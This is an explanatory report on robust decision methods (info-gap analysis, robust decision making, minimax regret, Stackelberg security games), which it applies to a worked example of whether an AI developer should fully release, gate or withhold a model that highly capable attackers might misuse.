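
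### Inspections at a port

Several security studies have applied info-gap ideas to attackers whose probability is unknown. In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005), Moffitt, Stranlund and Field consider how many incoming shipping containers to inspect for a terrorist weapon. Inspecting more containers always lowers the risk of a successful attack but costs more. The inspections must achieve a minimum expected utility, an average that allows for dislike of risk. They found that robustness may not rise steadily with the number of inspections.

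*Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget* (Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues, 2006), a sister study, works through a similar problem with numbers. At an invented port, 1,000 vessels call each year, and one of them may carry a harmful species, with a completely unknown probability p. Letting the species through would cost about $100 million. Each inspection costs more than the one before, so the port's $5 million inspection budget covers only 224 vessels.

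Anyone who dislikes risk must find the port's plan at least as good as a benchmark in which the port inspects 950 vessels and the species gets through 5% of the time. Moffitt and colleagues found that inspecting 68 vessels was the most robust affordable plan, meeting this requirement for any p up to 0.521. Inspecting 224 vessels costs much more and, by their formula, meets it only up to about 0.43. They put the cost of the 68-vessel plan at about $5 million in one place and half the budget in another, but their cost function gives about $0.46 million.

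This result does not imply that a developer should spend less on checking users. The benchmark costs $90 million to guard against a loss of $100 million, so almost any alternative does better. By the same formula, a port that inspected nothing would meet the requirement for any p up to about 0.51. Moffitt and colleagues also show that the advantage of inspecting less disappears when a failure costs far more than the inspections. If the loss were $1 billion, spending the whole budget would be the better choice under their formula, and a ruinous attack through an AI model is closer to that case.

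Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, use a simpler requirement, which is that the expected loss from an attack must stay within a limit. A country has N pathways through which an attack could come and defends n of them, chosen at random. It can also spend money on reducing L, the loss from a successful attack. The highest attack probability at which it stays within the limit is

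(limit × N) ÷ [L × (N − n)].

If 900 of 1,000 pathways are defended, the loss is 10,000 and the limit is 20, the answer is 2%. The undefended share, here a tenth, corresponds to exposure in the running example.

Doubling the limit doubles the attack probability that the country can withstand, but doesn't change the best way to divide a fixed budget between defending pathways and reducing the loss. If the budget grows, the country should spend more on defence and less on reducing the loss, because each extra defended pathway adds more robustness than the last. Stricter user checks also bring growing gains. Cutting exposure from 10% to 5% raises the q that vetted access can withstand from 6% to 12%, and cutting it to 2.5% raises q to 24%. But Stranlund and Field assume that the attacker doesn't care which pathway to use, and a highly capable attacker would probably look for an undefended one.

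### Defence spending

*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) models a country that divides its defence budget between two kinds of force. High-technology forces, which rely on precision weapons and information networks, keep losses low in most attacks but sometimes fail catastrophically. Traditional forces, with many troops and heavy armour, lead to higher losses in an ordinary attack but make extreme damage less likely.

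The country has best estimates of the probability of being attacked within a decade and of how the damage would be distributed. Both depend on how much it spends, and both could be wrong by the same proportion. If the error is 14%, for instance, then in the worst case an attack is 14% more likely than estimated, damage above the median is 14% more likely, and damage below it is 14% less likely. The requirement is a limit on how much welfare the country could lose, compared with the best result its estimates predict. Ben-Gad and colleagues express this limit as a share of consumption.

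| Largest tolerated loss | High-technology spending (% of GDP) | Traditional spending (% of GDP) | Error the plan survives | Loss if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.27 | 2.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.15 | 4.02 | 14% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 5.97 | 6.22 | 30% | 1.26% |
| 20% | 7.61 | 11.56 | 67% | 4.88% |

Robustness costs little at first. If its estimates are right, the country gives up only 0.33% of consumption to protect itself against errors of 14%. Most of the extra money goes to traditional forces. Even with total spending fixed at 20% of GDP, the most robust plan moves 1.4 percentage points from high-technology to traditional forces. This raises the loss under the best estimates only from 5.27% to 5.41%.

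Ben-Gad and colleagues chose the functions for illustration, and the move towards traditional forces follows largely from their assumption that these forces prevent extreme damage. The errors are small for a problem with so little evidence. An error of 14% turns an estimated attack probability of 40% into about 46%. A guess about a highly capable attacker could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

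They also discuss two historical cases. France spent 0.5% to 1% of its output each year from 1930 to 1935 on the Maginot line, a chain of forts meant to stop a German invasion with few French casualties. Nearly all the forts worked as intended in 1940, but German tanks went round them through the Ardennes, which Marshal Pétain had judged impassable. In Iraq in 2003, an American battalion of 1,000 soldiers captured a bridge near Baghdad. It had intercepted word of one approaching Iraqi brigade, but three arrived, with 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. The information network gave no warning of the other two, but the battalion's heavy armour protected it.

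Both stories fit the argument, but Ben-Gad and colleagues identified the robust option after the outcome was known. That option was the newer doctrine of fast armoured units in the French case and the older heavy divisions in the Iraqi case. A French planner in 1930 who ran an info-gap analysis using a model that assumed Pétain's view of the Ardennes might well have chosen the forts.

### Whether robustness is the worst-case rule in disguise

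The method's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher who began a campaign in 2006 to stop it spreading in Australia. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), Sniedovich argues that info-gap robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin model, and that Ben-Haim reinvented an older idea, the "radius of stability". Engineers use it to measure how far they can disturb a system before it becomes unstable.

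Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) uses a game that makes the first claim easier to see. In the running example, the developer names a value of h, and a hostile opponent then picks the worst q in the set for that h. The developer scores h if the option still meets the requirement, but suffers an unlimited penalty if it doesn't. With a tolerable loss of 20, the best score the developer can guarantee with full release is 1.4, which is the robustness of full release.

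Ben-Haim replies that a worst-case analysis needs a meaningful bound on the uncertainty, while info-gap analysis is meant for people who can't state one. The two methods sometimes recommend different policies.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the two methods differ in practice. Ben-Gad and colleagues note that an option's lowest payoff at a given error equals the requirement exactly when its robustness equals that error. An upper bound of 3% gives vetted access a worst payoff of 10, and a requirement of 10 gives it a robustness of 5, so it meets the requirement up to q = 3%. Both calculations use the same line on a graph, but the developer has to defend the upper bound in the first and the requirement in the second. A company with a fixed limit on losses may find the requirement easier to defend.

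### Whether the result depends on a bad guess

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Info-gap analysis is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be no better than "a wild guess, or even a rumor", according to Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. Yet the analysis searches outwards from that estimate and stops at the first value where the option fails. The method gives no reason to think the true value is near the estimate, and an option that does well near it may do badly almost everywhere else. Sniedovich calls this "voodoo decision theory" because it claims to get reliable results from unreliable inputs.

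Ben-Haim calls an earlier version of this criticism "tendentious" and says it misses the point. Every method starts from some model, and that doesn't make the analysis local. The analyst can be confident in an option only near the model if its robustness is small, but over a wide area if its robustness is large. Ben-Haim adds that in many situations the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, even though nobody knows the probabilities.

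Ben-Haim's defence holds for the running example when q is the only unknown. With a tolerable loss of 20, full release is acceptable for q up to 1.2% and vetted access for q up to 6%, whatever the guess. Changing the guess to 0.1% raises the robustness of full release to 11 and that of vetted access to 59, so vetted access stays ahead, as it does for any guess at which both options meet the requirement. Vetted access is also at least as likely to succeed as full release, whatever probabilities are assigned to the values of q, because it succeeds at every value where full release does.

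But then the guess adds nothing to the ranking, and the developer could compare 1.2% with 6% and leave out h altogether. Some studies avoid the objection in much this way, by doing without the guess. The port study and Stranlund and Field's model measure robustness directly as the highest probability a plan can survive. According to Sniedovich, the 2005 container study doesn't search outwards from a guess either, but measures the size of the whole set of safe values, and so isn't really info-gap analysis.

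The guess starts to matter when there is a second unknown. Suppose the developer is also unsure about exposure, guesses that it is 0.1, and lets both numbers grow by the factor 1 + h. At a guess of 0.5% for q, the lowest payoff of vetted access is

40 − 5(1 + h)².

The loss depends on q multiplied by exposure, and both grow with h, so the factor 1 + h is squared. The payoff reaches −20 when (1 + h)² = 12, so h is 2.46. The payoff from full release doesn't depend on exposure, so its h stays at 1.4.

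| Guess for q | Full release | Vetted access, exposure known | Vetted access, exposure uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4 | 11 | 2.46 |
| 0.24% | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 59 | 6.75 |

Vetted access is more robust than full release if the guess is 0.5%, but less robust if the guess is 0.1%. The ranking changes at 0.24%. Two reasonable experts could easily give guesses on either side of that figure, so Sniedovich's objection holds here. Ben-Haim's reply doesn't make the ranking reliable, because at a guess of 0.1% both options are highly robust and the developer still has to choose between them.

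The ranking also depends on how the sets grow. If the developer has tested its user checks, it might let exposure grow only a quarter as fast as q. At a guess of 0.1%, the robustness of vetted access then rises from 6.75 to 13.1, putting it ahead of full release again. To defend either ranking, the developer would have to justify pairing an error of a given size in q with a particular size of error in exposure, and there may be no evidence about that.

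Comparing when each option fails avoids this difficulty. Full release meets the requirement if q is at most 1.2%. Vetted access meets it if q multiplied by exposure is at most 0.6%. For full release to succeed where vetted access fails, q would have to be between 0.6% and 1.2%, and more than half of the danger would have to get past the user checks. For vetted access to succeed where full release fails, q would have to be above 1.2%, and the checks would have to keep exposure at or below 0.6% divided by q, which is 20% when q is 3%. The developer can't observe q, but it can test the checks by hiring people to pose as legitimate customers and seeing how many get through.

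## Testing release plans across many possible futures

When both q and exposure were uncertain, asking when each form of release would fail was more useful than ranking the forms by info-gap robustness. In robust decision making, analysts ask that question across many unknowns at once and use the answers to improve the plans.

### How the procedure works

Lempert and Popper developed the method at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, from work done there in the early 1990s. They wanted to find near-term actions that would work reasonably well whatever happens. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

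An ordinary risk analysis begins by settling how likely each future is and then ranks the options. Robust decision making begins with the plans.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available plans, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them.
2. A computer calculates how each plan performs under many combinations of the uncertain quantities. Each combination is one future.
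3. Analysts look for the conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
4. Someone changes the plan, or proposes a new one, to deal with those conditions.
5. The computer tests the new plan, and the cycle repeats.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes an early climate policy study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. The model had far too many possible combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts then concentrated on the five quantities that mattered most.

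They found that adding subsidies to a tax could help if energy users had varied preferences and either the technologies improved greatly with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. A government can use this result to decide what to find out, even if nobody can say how likely those conditions are.

### An example with 27 futures

Suppose the developer in the running example is unsure about three numbers. The attack probability, q, could be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. The exposure of vetted access could be 5%, 10% or 50%. The loss from an attack could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 units. Combining these values gives 27 possible futures. The benefits are still 100 for full release and 40 for vetted access, and a plan fails if its payoff is below −20.

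The average yearly loss under full release is q times the loss, and full release fails when this product is more than 120. This table gives the product.

| Attack probability (q) | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |

Three of the nine products are above 120. Each occurs in three futures, one for each exposure, so full release fails in nine futures.

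Vetted access never fails when the product is 100 or less, because even at 50% exposure its payoff is 40 − 50 = −10. Its payoffs in the other nine futures are as follows:

| Average loss under full release | Exposure 5% | Exposure 10% | Exposure 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | −10 | −210 |
| 1,000 | −10 | −60 | −460 |
| 5,000 | −210 | −460 | −2,460 |

Six of these payoffs are below −20, so vetted access fails in six futures. Withholding always yields 0 and never fails.

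### Finding what the failures have in common

Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. Analysts judge a description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all the futures in which the plan fails that the description includes. Density is the share of the futures it includes in which the plan fails.

A person can search 27 futures by eye, but a real study may have thousands, with dozens of uncertain quantities. One common algorithm starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density of failures. Analysts decide when to stop, because a smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage. Here are four possible descriptions of the failures of vetted access.

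| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q at least 1% and loss at least 10,000 | 12 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| q × loss at least 500 | 9 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| q × loss at least 500 and exposure at least 10% | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| q × loss at least 500 and exposure 50% | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |

The second description is better because it excludes the combination of a 1% probability and a loss of 10,000, where vetted access does not fail at any level of exposure.

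Working backwards from failure also makes the experts' job easier. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) gives an example based on Boston's water supply. The planners wanted at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs fall short. Climate scientists then only had to judge whether the future would be too dry, which is much easier than forecasting the local climate in detail. Similarly, experts who disagree about both q and the loss might still agree on whether q times the loss could reach 500.

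Helgeson adds that a dividing line drawn for one plan may not suit another. Full release fails whenever the product is above 120, regardless of exposure.

### Improving the plan

Of the nine futures where q times the loss is at least 500, vetted access fails in three if exposure is 50%, two if it is 10%, and one if it is 5%.

This suggests testing the user checks first, then opening the model to vetted users if exposure is 5% or less and withholding it otherwise. Assuming the test is accurate, this new plan fails in only one future, where q is 5% and the loss is 100,000. To succeed in that future too, the developer would have to reduce exposure to 1.2%.

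The new plan avoids five of the six failures, but in ten other futures the developer withholds a model that would have brought a gain under vetted access. If the developer accepted an exposure of up to 10%, it would miss a gain in only four futures but would fail in three. The plan also depends on the accuracy of the test, and a highly capable attacker may be better at posing as a customer than the testers the developer hires.

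### Why withholding looks perfect

As in info-gap analysis, withholding meets the requirement in every case, here all 27 futures, because the requirement only limits losses. In nine of these futures, full release would bring at least 90 units a year, and a developer who withholds the model gives up that gain without breaching the limit of −20. If the requirement were instead a gain of at least 10 units, withholding would fail in all 27 futures, full release in 15 and vetted access in 10.

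RAND's analysts often measure a plan's performance by regret, the gap between its payoff and the best available payoff in the same future. The developer must then decide how much regret to tolerate. This table compares the three original options.

| Largest tolerable regret | Failures: full release | Failures: vetted access | Failures: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
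| 60 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Vetted access has the most failures at a limit of 50 and the fewest at a limit of 60. In nine of the mildest futures, it yields between 50 and 60 units less than full release, so raising the limit from 50 to 60 turns all nine from failures into successes. A reviewer who sees only one row of this table could easily be misled, so the developer should report how the ranking changes with the limit and explain why the limit it chose is reasonable.

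### An application to terrorism insurance

In 2007, RAND used the method to study the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a US law that was due to expire at the end of that year. Congress had passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the law, the government covers part of insurers' losses from the largest attacks. Nobody could say how likely an attack was, how many businesses would buy insurance, or how much the government would pay uninsured victims after an attack.

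*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared what would happen if Congress kept the federal terrorism insurance law, let it expire, or kept it and also required insurers to offer cover for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Keeping the law did better than letting it expire for conventional attacks, but none of the three options dealt well with unconventional attacks.

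The result for the extra requirement was surprising. In PropertyCasualty360's *Rand Study to Back TRIA Extension* (2007), the RAND economist Lloyd Dixon explained that premiums would rise to pay for the new cover, so fewer businesses would buy even conventional cover, and the outcomes would be much as if the law had expired.

RAND then looked for a version of the plan without this weakness. By October, according to Insurance Journal (2007), the team had found that compulsory cover could work better with a lower threshold for government help and a firmer guarantee that insurers would not have to pay for insured losses above the programme's $100 billion cap. Lempert called this "a robust strategy" because it dealt with insurers' uncertainty about losses above the cap.

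The study also found that the existing law typically saved taxpayers money if a conventional attack caused less than $40 billion in property and workers' compensation losses, which is more than the 2001 attacks caused. Without the law, more victims would be uninsured, and the government would probably compensate many of them. A 2014 follow-up, RAND's *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire*, put this threshold at about $50 billion.

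Dixon also said that the law cost taxpayers less than letting it expire in 76% of the cases examined. RAND chose those cases, so this doesn't mean that the law had a 76% chance of saving money. The $40 billion figure is more useful because a member of Congress can ask whether a larger attack is plausible. But RAND still assumed that attacks above $40 billion were far less likely than smaller ones when it claimed that the law reduced the average yearly cost to taxpayers. That assumption is about probabilities, but it is much weaker than an estimate of either probability.

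### Proposals for AI

Researchers have begun to recommend these methods for AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, introduces simulation models of systems in which people and technology interact, and explains how to look for policies that serve several goals under many assumptions.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that policies based on forecasts tend to fail because people either can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it and are unprepared when it is wrong. Mengesha recommends robust decision making instead. The paper also criticises AI companies for planning mainly to prevent harm and preparing little for what happens if prevention fails. Their policies specify when a company must tighten its own safeguards, for example, but include no explicit plan for a cyberattack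 that disables biosafety controls in research laboratories.

Under the proposed remedy, a "Scenario Response Registry", a public authority would publish a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. People who can't agree on the probability of an attack can still say how they would respond to one. A developer deciding whether to release a capability could use these plans to better estimate the losses from an attack, which depend partly on how quickly others react.

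Like *Dark Speculation*, AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes copying the terrorism insurance programme's scenario exercise for catastrophic AI risk. The insurers' estimates of total losses would also be more useful for estimating the size of the loss than for estimating q.

These ideas are reasonable, but there seems to be no published study that takes an AI release decision through the whole cycle of simulating, finding failures and improving the plan. The terrorism insurance study had an existing market to model, but a developer would have to model attackers nobody has observed. Running thousands of futures wouldn't correct a mistake built into all of them.

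### Whether counting futures brings in probabilities

Robust decision making is meant for people who can't defend a probability, but "fails in 9 of 27 futures" is easy to read as a one-third chance of failure. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method implicitly relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. Preferring the plan that succeeds in more futures requires a way to measure "more", and the obvious way is to weight every future equally. They point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in an influential 1972 paper that their robustness measure gave the same answers as treating all the possibilities as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

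Some comparisons avoid the objection. With the limit of −20, vetted access fails only in futures where full release also fails, so we can compare the two without counting futures.

When two plans fail in different futures, comparing them by counting failures makes the result depend on which values the developer tests. With a tolerable regret of 60, full release and withholding each fail in nine futures, with no overlap. If the developer adds 0.01% as a fourth possible value for q, withholding fails in 18 of the 36 futures and full release still fails in nine. If the fourth value is 10% instead, full release fails in 15 and withholding still fails in nine. Choosing the values has the same effect as choosing probabilities, but is easier to overlook.

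Analysts can instead count probability distributions. They take a set of distributions that fit the evidence, calculate each plan's average result under each one, and prefer the plan whose average is acceptable under the most distributions. But this may only replace the question of how likely the event is with the question of how likely each distribution is. Savage argued that someone who has probabilities for the possible distributions also has a single probability for the event. A developer who is 50% confident that the right figure for q is 1% and 50% confident that it is 5% has, in effect, a q of 3%.

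Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person would have no exact probability, and the whole set of distributions best describes what to believe. If so, no single distribution would be correct, and the weights would not be probabilities.

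They acknowledge two weaknesses in the reply. First, supporters of robust decision making often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. Second, the reply doesn't work for the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. A developer who uses counts should therefore show whether the ranking of release plans stays the same under a different set of futures, and rely more on comparisons that don't require counting.

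### Why settle for good enough

Much of this work relies on a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Info-gap analysis uses a version of this rule that measures width by how far circumstances can depart from a best guess before the outcome is no longer good enough.

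The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough, which saves effort. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that saving effort can't justify robust satisficing, because the decision-maker already has all the plans to compare. It isn't obvious why the decision-maker should then count the futures in which a plan is good enough rather than those in which it is best.

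In the running example, full release is the best option in 12 of the 27 futures, withholding in eight and vetted access in five. Full release and withholding tie in the other two. A developer who picked the option that is best in the most futures would choose full release, even though it loses between 400 and 4,900 units in nine futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad draw their own answer from voting theory, treating each probability distribution that fits the evidence as a voter. Counting how many distributions rank an option first is like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate.

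When each voter picks one option, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two slightly different mixes, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most people who like one mix would support both, so one of the mixes would probably win. A developer would have the same problem if it listed several similar forms of vetted access and counted the futures in which each plan ranked first.

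This is a good argument against counting first places, but it doesn't determine where to set the standard for "good enough". If voters approved only of their favourites, approval voting would give the same result as an ordinary election. Mogensen and Thorstad also advise against defining the standard by regret, although RAND's analysts often do. One drawback of using regret is menu dependence, which means that a plan could stop being acceptable just because other plans were added to the list.

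A pass mark also doesn't show the size of a failure. Helgeson notes that dividing futures into successes and failures groups very different outcomes together. The failures of vetted access range from −60 to −2,460, but each counts once. A plan that fails narrowly in three futures would look worse than one that fails ruinously in two. This is a serious fault in a decision about highly capable attackers, so the developer should count the failures and also examine the worst ones individually.

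It is also hard to test whether the method leads to better decisions. Lempert and colleagues have said that this needs empirical testing, but Mogensen and Thorstad reply that there are no results yet for long-term policies, and that existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them.

Helgeson defends these methods more modestly, as mainly useful for structuring a decision. Much of decision theory starts from a finished table of options, states and outcomes, and robust decision making helps people draw up that table. In the example, the developer used it to learn that exposure was worth measuring and to find a plan that wasn't on the original list. Neither result depends on how anyone weights the futures, because lower exposure can only improve the payoff of vetted access. But the choice between the new plan and withholding depends on how much benefit the developer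 is willing to give up to avoid the one remaining failure.

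## When attackers respond to the release decision

So far the running example has used the same value of q for all three options. That would suit a danger such as a storm, whose probability doesn't depend on what the developer decides, but a highly capable attacker can read the release announcement and respond to it.

Suppose q is 0.5% with only the attackers already interested in the model, but full release would attract others and raise it to 2%. A developer who uses 0.5% for every option expects 50 units from full release and 35 from vetted access, so they choose full release. Its expected value is actually 100 − (10,000 × 2%) = −100 units, while vetted access would have attracted no new attackers and kept its expected value of 35. Full release is the better option only if it raises q by less than 0.15 percentage points, to below 0.65%.

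Exposure can change in the same way. If access is vetted, an attacker who would have used an open account may set up a fake company or lose interest.

The developer can deal with both problems by treating the attacker's type, instead of q, as the unknown. Each type is a state, and the developer works out what each type would do under each option. This resembles Rios and Rios Insua's adversarial risk analysis, except that the developer doesn't need probabilities for the types.

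Suppose an attempt through an open account costs the attacker 5 units and succeeds 2% of the time. An attempt through a vetted account costs 20 units, because the attacker needs a convincing false identity, and succeeds 0.5% of the time. Attacker A values success at 1,000 units and attacker B at 10,000.

Under full release, A and B both attack. A, for instance, expects to gain (2% × 1,000) − 5 = 15. Under vetted access, A expects (0.5% × 1,000) − 20 = −15 and does not attack, but B expects 30 and still attacks. The developer's payoffs are as follows.

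| Attacker | Full release | Vetted access | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| A | −100 | 40 | 0 |
| B | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| **Worst payoff** | **−100** | **−10** | **0** |
| **Largest regret** | **140** | **60** | **100** |

The worst-case rule favours withholding and minimax regret favours vetted access, as they did when q ranged from 0 to 5%. But the developer could now also improve vetted access by making a vetted account cost more than 50 units to get, which would keep B away too. Vetted access would then yield 40 in every row, and the worst-case rule would choose it as well. When q is fixed, making attacks more expensive appears to help only if it also stops more attempts.

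### Games in which the defender moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees it before responding. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published the idea in 1934. In the security version, the defender leads and the attacker follows. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) lists Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals and the US Coast Guard among the users of this version.

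The defender typically has more targets than guards and chooses how often to guard each target. The attacker learns these frequencies, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. For an AI developer, the targets could be ways of reaching a model, such as an open account, a false identity or a stolen password, and the guards would be the staff and tools that watch each one.

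To predict the attack, the defender needs to know what each target is worth to the attacker. Nobody knows this exactly, so Kiekintveld and colleagues give each of the attacker's payoffs a range of possible values, without assigning probabilities within the range, and look for the defender's plan with the best worst case.

For any plan, each target has a least amount it could be worth to the attacker. R is the largest of these amounts. An attacker can always get at least R, so would never choose a target that is certain to be worth less. The attacker might choose any of the other targets, so the plan's worst case is the defender's lowest payoff among them.

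To find the best plan, an algorithm tests payoffs that the defender might be able to guarantee. For each target, it calculates the least guarding that would make an attack there tolerable or deter the attacker. If the total exceeds the guards available, the algorithm tries a lower payoff, and otherwise it tries a higher one. The method solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a standard exact method took for 300.

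In 200 randomly generated games, allowing for uncertainty lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the original estimates of the attacker's payoffs were right. But the defender always lost between 10 and 20 units from a successful attack in these games. The reduction in payoff could be very different when one attack is ruinous and the rest are minor.

*Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) applies minimax regret to the same kind of game. Its example has three targets and one guard, and the attacker's payoffs could lie anywhere within the same wide ranges for each target.

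| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Guarding under worst-case rule | Guarding under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 44% |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 22% |

Under the worst-case rule, the guard always stays at target 1 because an unguarded attack there is the worst possible result, even though guarding it saves only one unit. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender loses 6 but would have gained 5 by guarding it, a regret of 11. The minimax regret plan reduces the largest regret to 6.2, but its worst payoff is −6.66 instead of −6.

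This plan is harder to compute, because the defender has to compare it with every other plan under every possible set of attacker payoffs. The algorithm starts with a small sample of these comparisons and finds the best plan for that sample. It then searches for the comparison in which that plan has the most regret, adds it to the sample and repeats. The sample gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable regret and the search gives an upper bound, so the analyst can see how far the plan could be from the optimum. With 20 targets, the algorithm got within 5% of the optimum in nine rounds.

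Nguyen and colleagues also use regret to decide what to ask intelligence experts. In one method, they ask about the target where a helpful answer would most reduce the largest regret. With 20 targets, this reduced regret significantly faster than asking about targets at random. A developer could use the same approach to decide whether it is more useful to learn what an attacker wants or what a false identity costs.

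### Attackers with different aims

Sometimes the defender can list a few kinds of attacker but doesn't know which one is coming. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) places sensors on an eight-by-eight grid that an attacker crosses to reach cash, gold or a diamond. One type of attacker values the cash most, and the other prefers the gold and the diamond. Each plans the best route around the sensors, and reaching a sensor ends the attack.

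With two sensors, the first type of attacker gains an average of 5.96 under the best plan against it, and the second type gains 6.56 under the best plan against it. Under the robust plan, they gain 6.12 and 7.04, so the plan's regrets are 0.16 and 0.48.

| Plan | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Robust plan | 0.48 |
| Built for the first type | 0.89 |
| Built for the second type | 1.49 |

A defender can have low regret and still be unsafe. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of sensors from one to three, attackers gained less, but the robust plan's largest regret rose from 0.22 to 0.77. With one sensor, no plan does much good, so the robust plan can't do much worse than the best one. A developer should therefore report the expected loss alongside the regret, especially when every available option is dangerous.

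### Attackers with unknown budgets

The main unknown about highly capable attackers may be how much they can spend. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, 2026) studies an organisation that protects data with a mixture of cryptographic algorithms and chooses how often to use each one. The attacker sees which algorithm protects a particular target, then picks the most profitable set of attack methods within a budget, k.

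If method j succeeds with probability s<sub>j</sub>, and the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − ∏(1 − s<sub>j</sub>).

The attacker multiplies this chance by the value of a breach and subtracts the cost of the methods. If there are few enough methods, a computer can find the best combination exactly. An approximate search can be dangerous because it may underestimate the attacker. In one illustration, it found an attack with a 42% chance of success when the best attack had a 61% chance.

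Each algorithm then has a value to the defender at each budget, written ℓ<sub>i</sub>(k). This is the value of the data times the chance that it stays safe, minus running costs, plus a bonus for resisting quantum computers. If the plan uses algorithm i for a share p<sub>i</sub> of the time, its regret at budget k is

V(k) − Σ p<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub>(k),

where V(k) is the most the defender could have achieved by knowing the budget in advance. The paper first prints this formula with the two terms reversed, but uses the right order in its calculations.

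Once the defender knows the attacker's best response at each budget, the regret changes in proportion to the shares. The problem is therefore a linear program, a standard type that computers solve quickly:

minimise t, subject to V(k) − Σ p<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub>(k) ≤ t for every budget k.

Here t is a ceiling on the regret, and the computer minimizes t. The shares must add up to one and stay within limits on cost, computing power, memory and delay. The plan must also meet a minimum average resistance to quantum computers and can't rely too heavily on one family of algorithms.

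Kouam and colleagues test attacker budgets of 11, 15, 20, 25 and 30. No algorithm becomes more valuable as the budget grows, so the worst-case plan is the best plan for a budget of 30. Their figures imply these payoffs.

| Attacker's budget | Best possible payoff | Worst-case plan | Minimax regret plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.2 | 43.9 | 66.9 |
| 15 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
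| 25 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |
| **Largest regret** | | **26.3** | **3.3** |

The worst-case plan is 3.3 units better against the two strongest attackers and 7 to 23 units worse against the others. It would be better on average only if the chance that the attacker has a budget of 25 or more were above about 68%.

In the model, an attacker with a budget of 12 can almost always break the AES-256 algorithm by measuring a device's power use, but an attacker with a budget of 11 can't break it. The worst-case plan therefore avoids AES-256, while the minimax regret plan uses it 17% of the time.

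Planning for the weakest attacker also does surprisingly well, with a largest regret of only 4.2. This is because no breach in this model is ruinous, so underestimating the attacker does fairly little harm. Applying the same approach to AI release would be dangerous. In the running example, with q between 0 and 5%, planning for no attacker means full release and a possible regret of 400.

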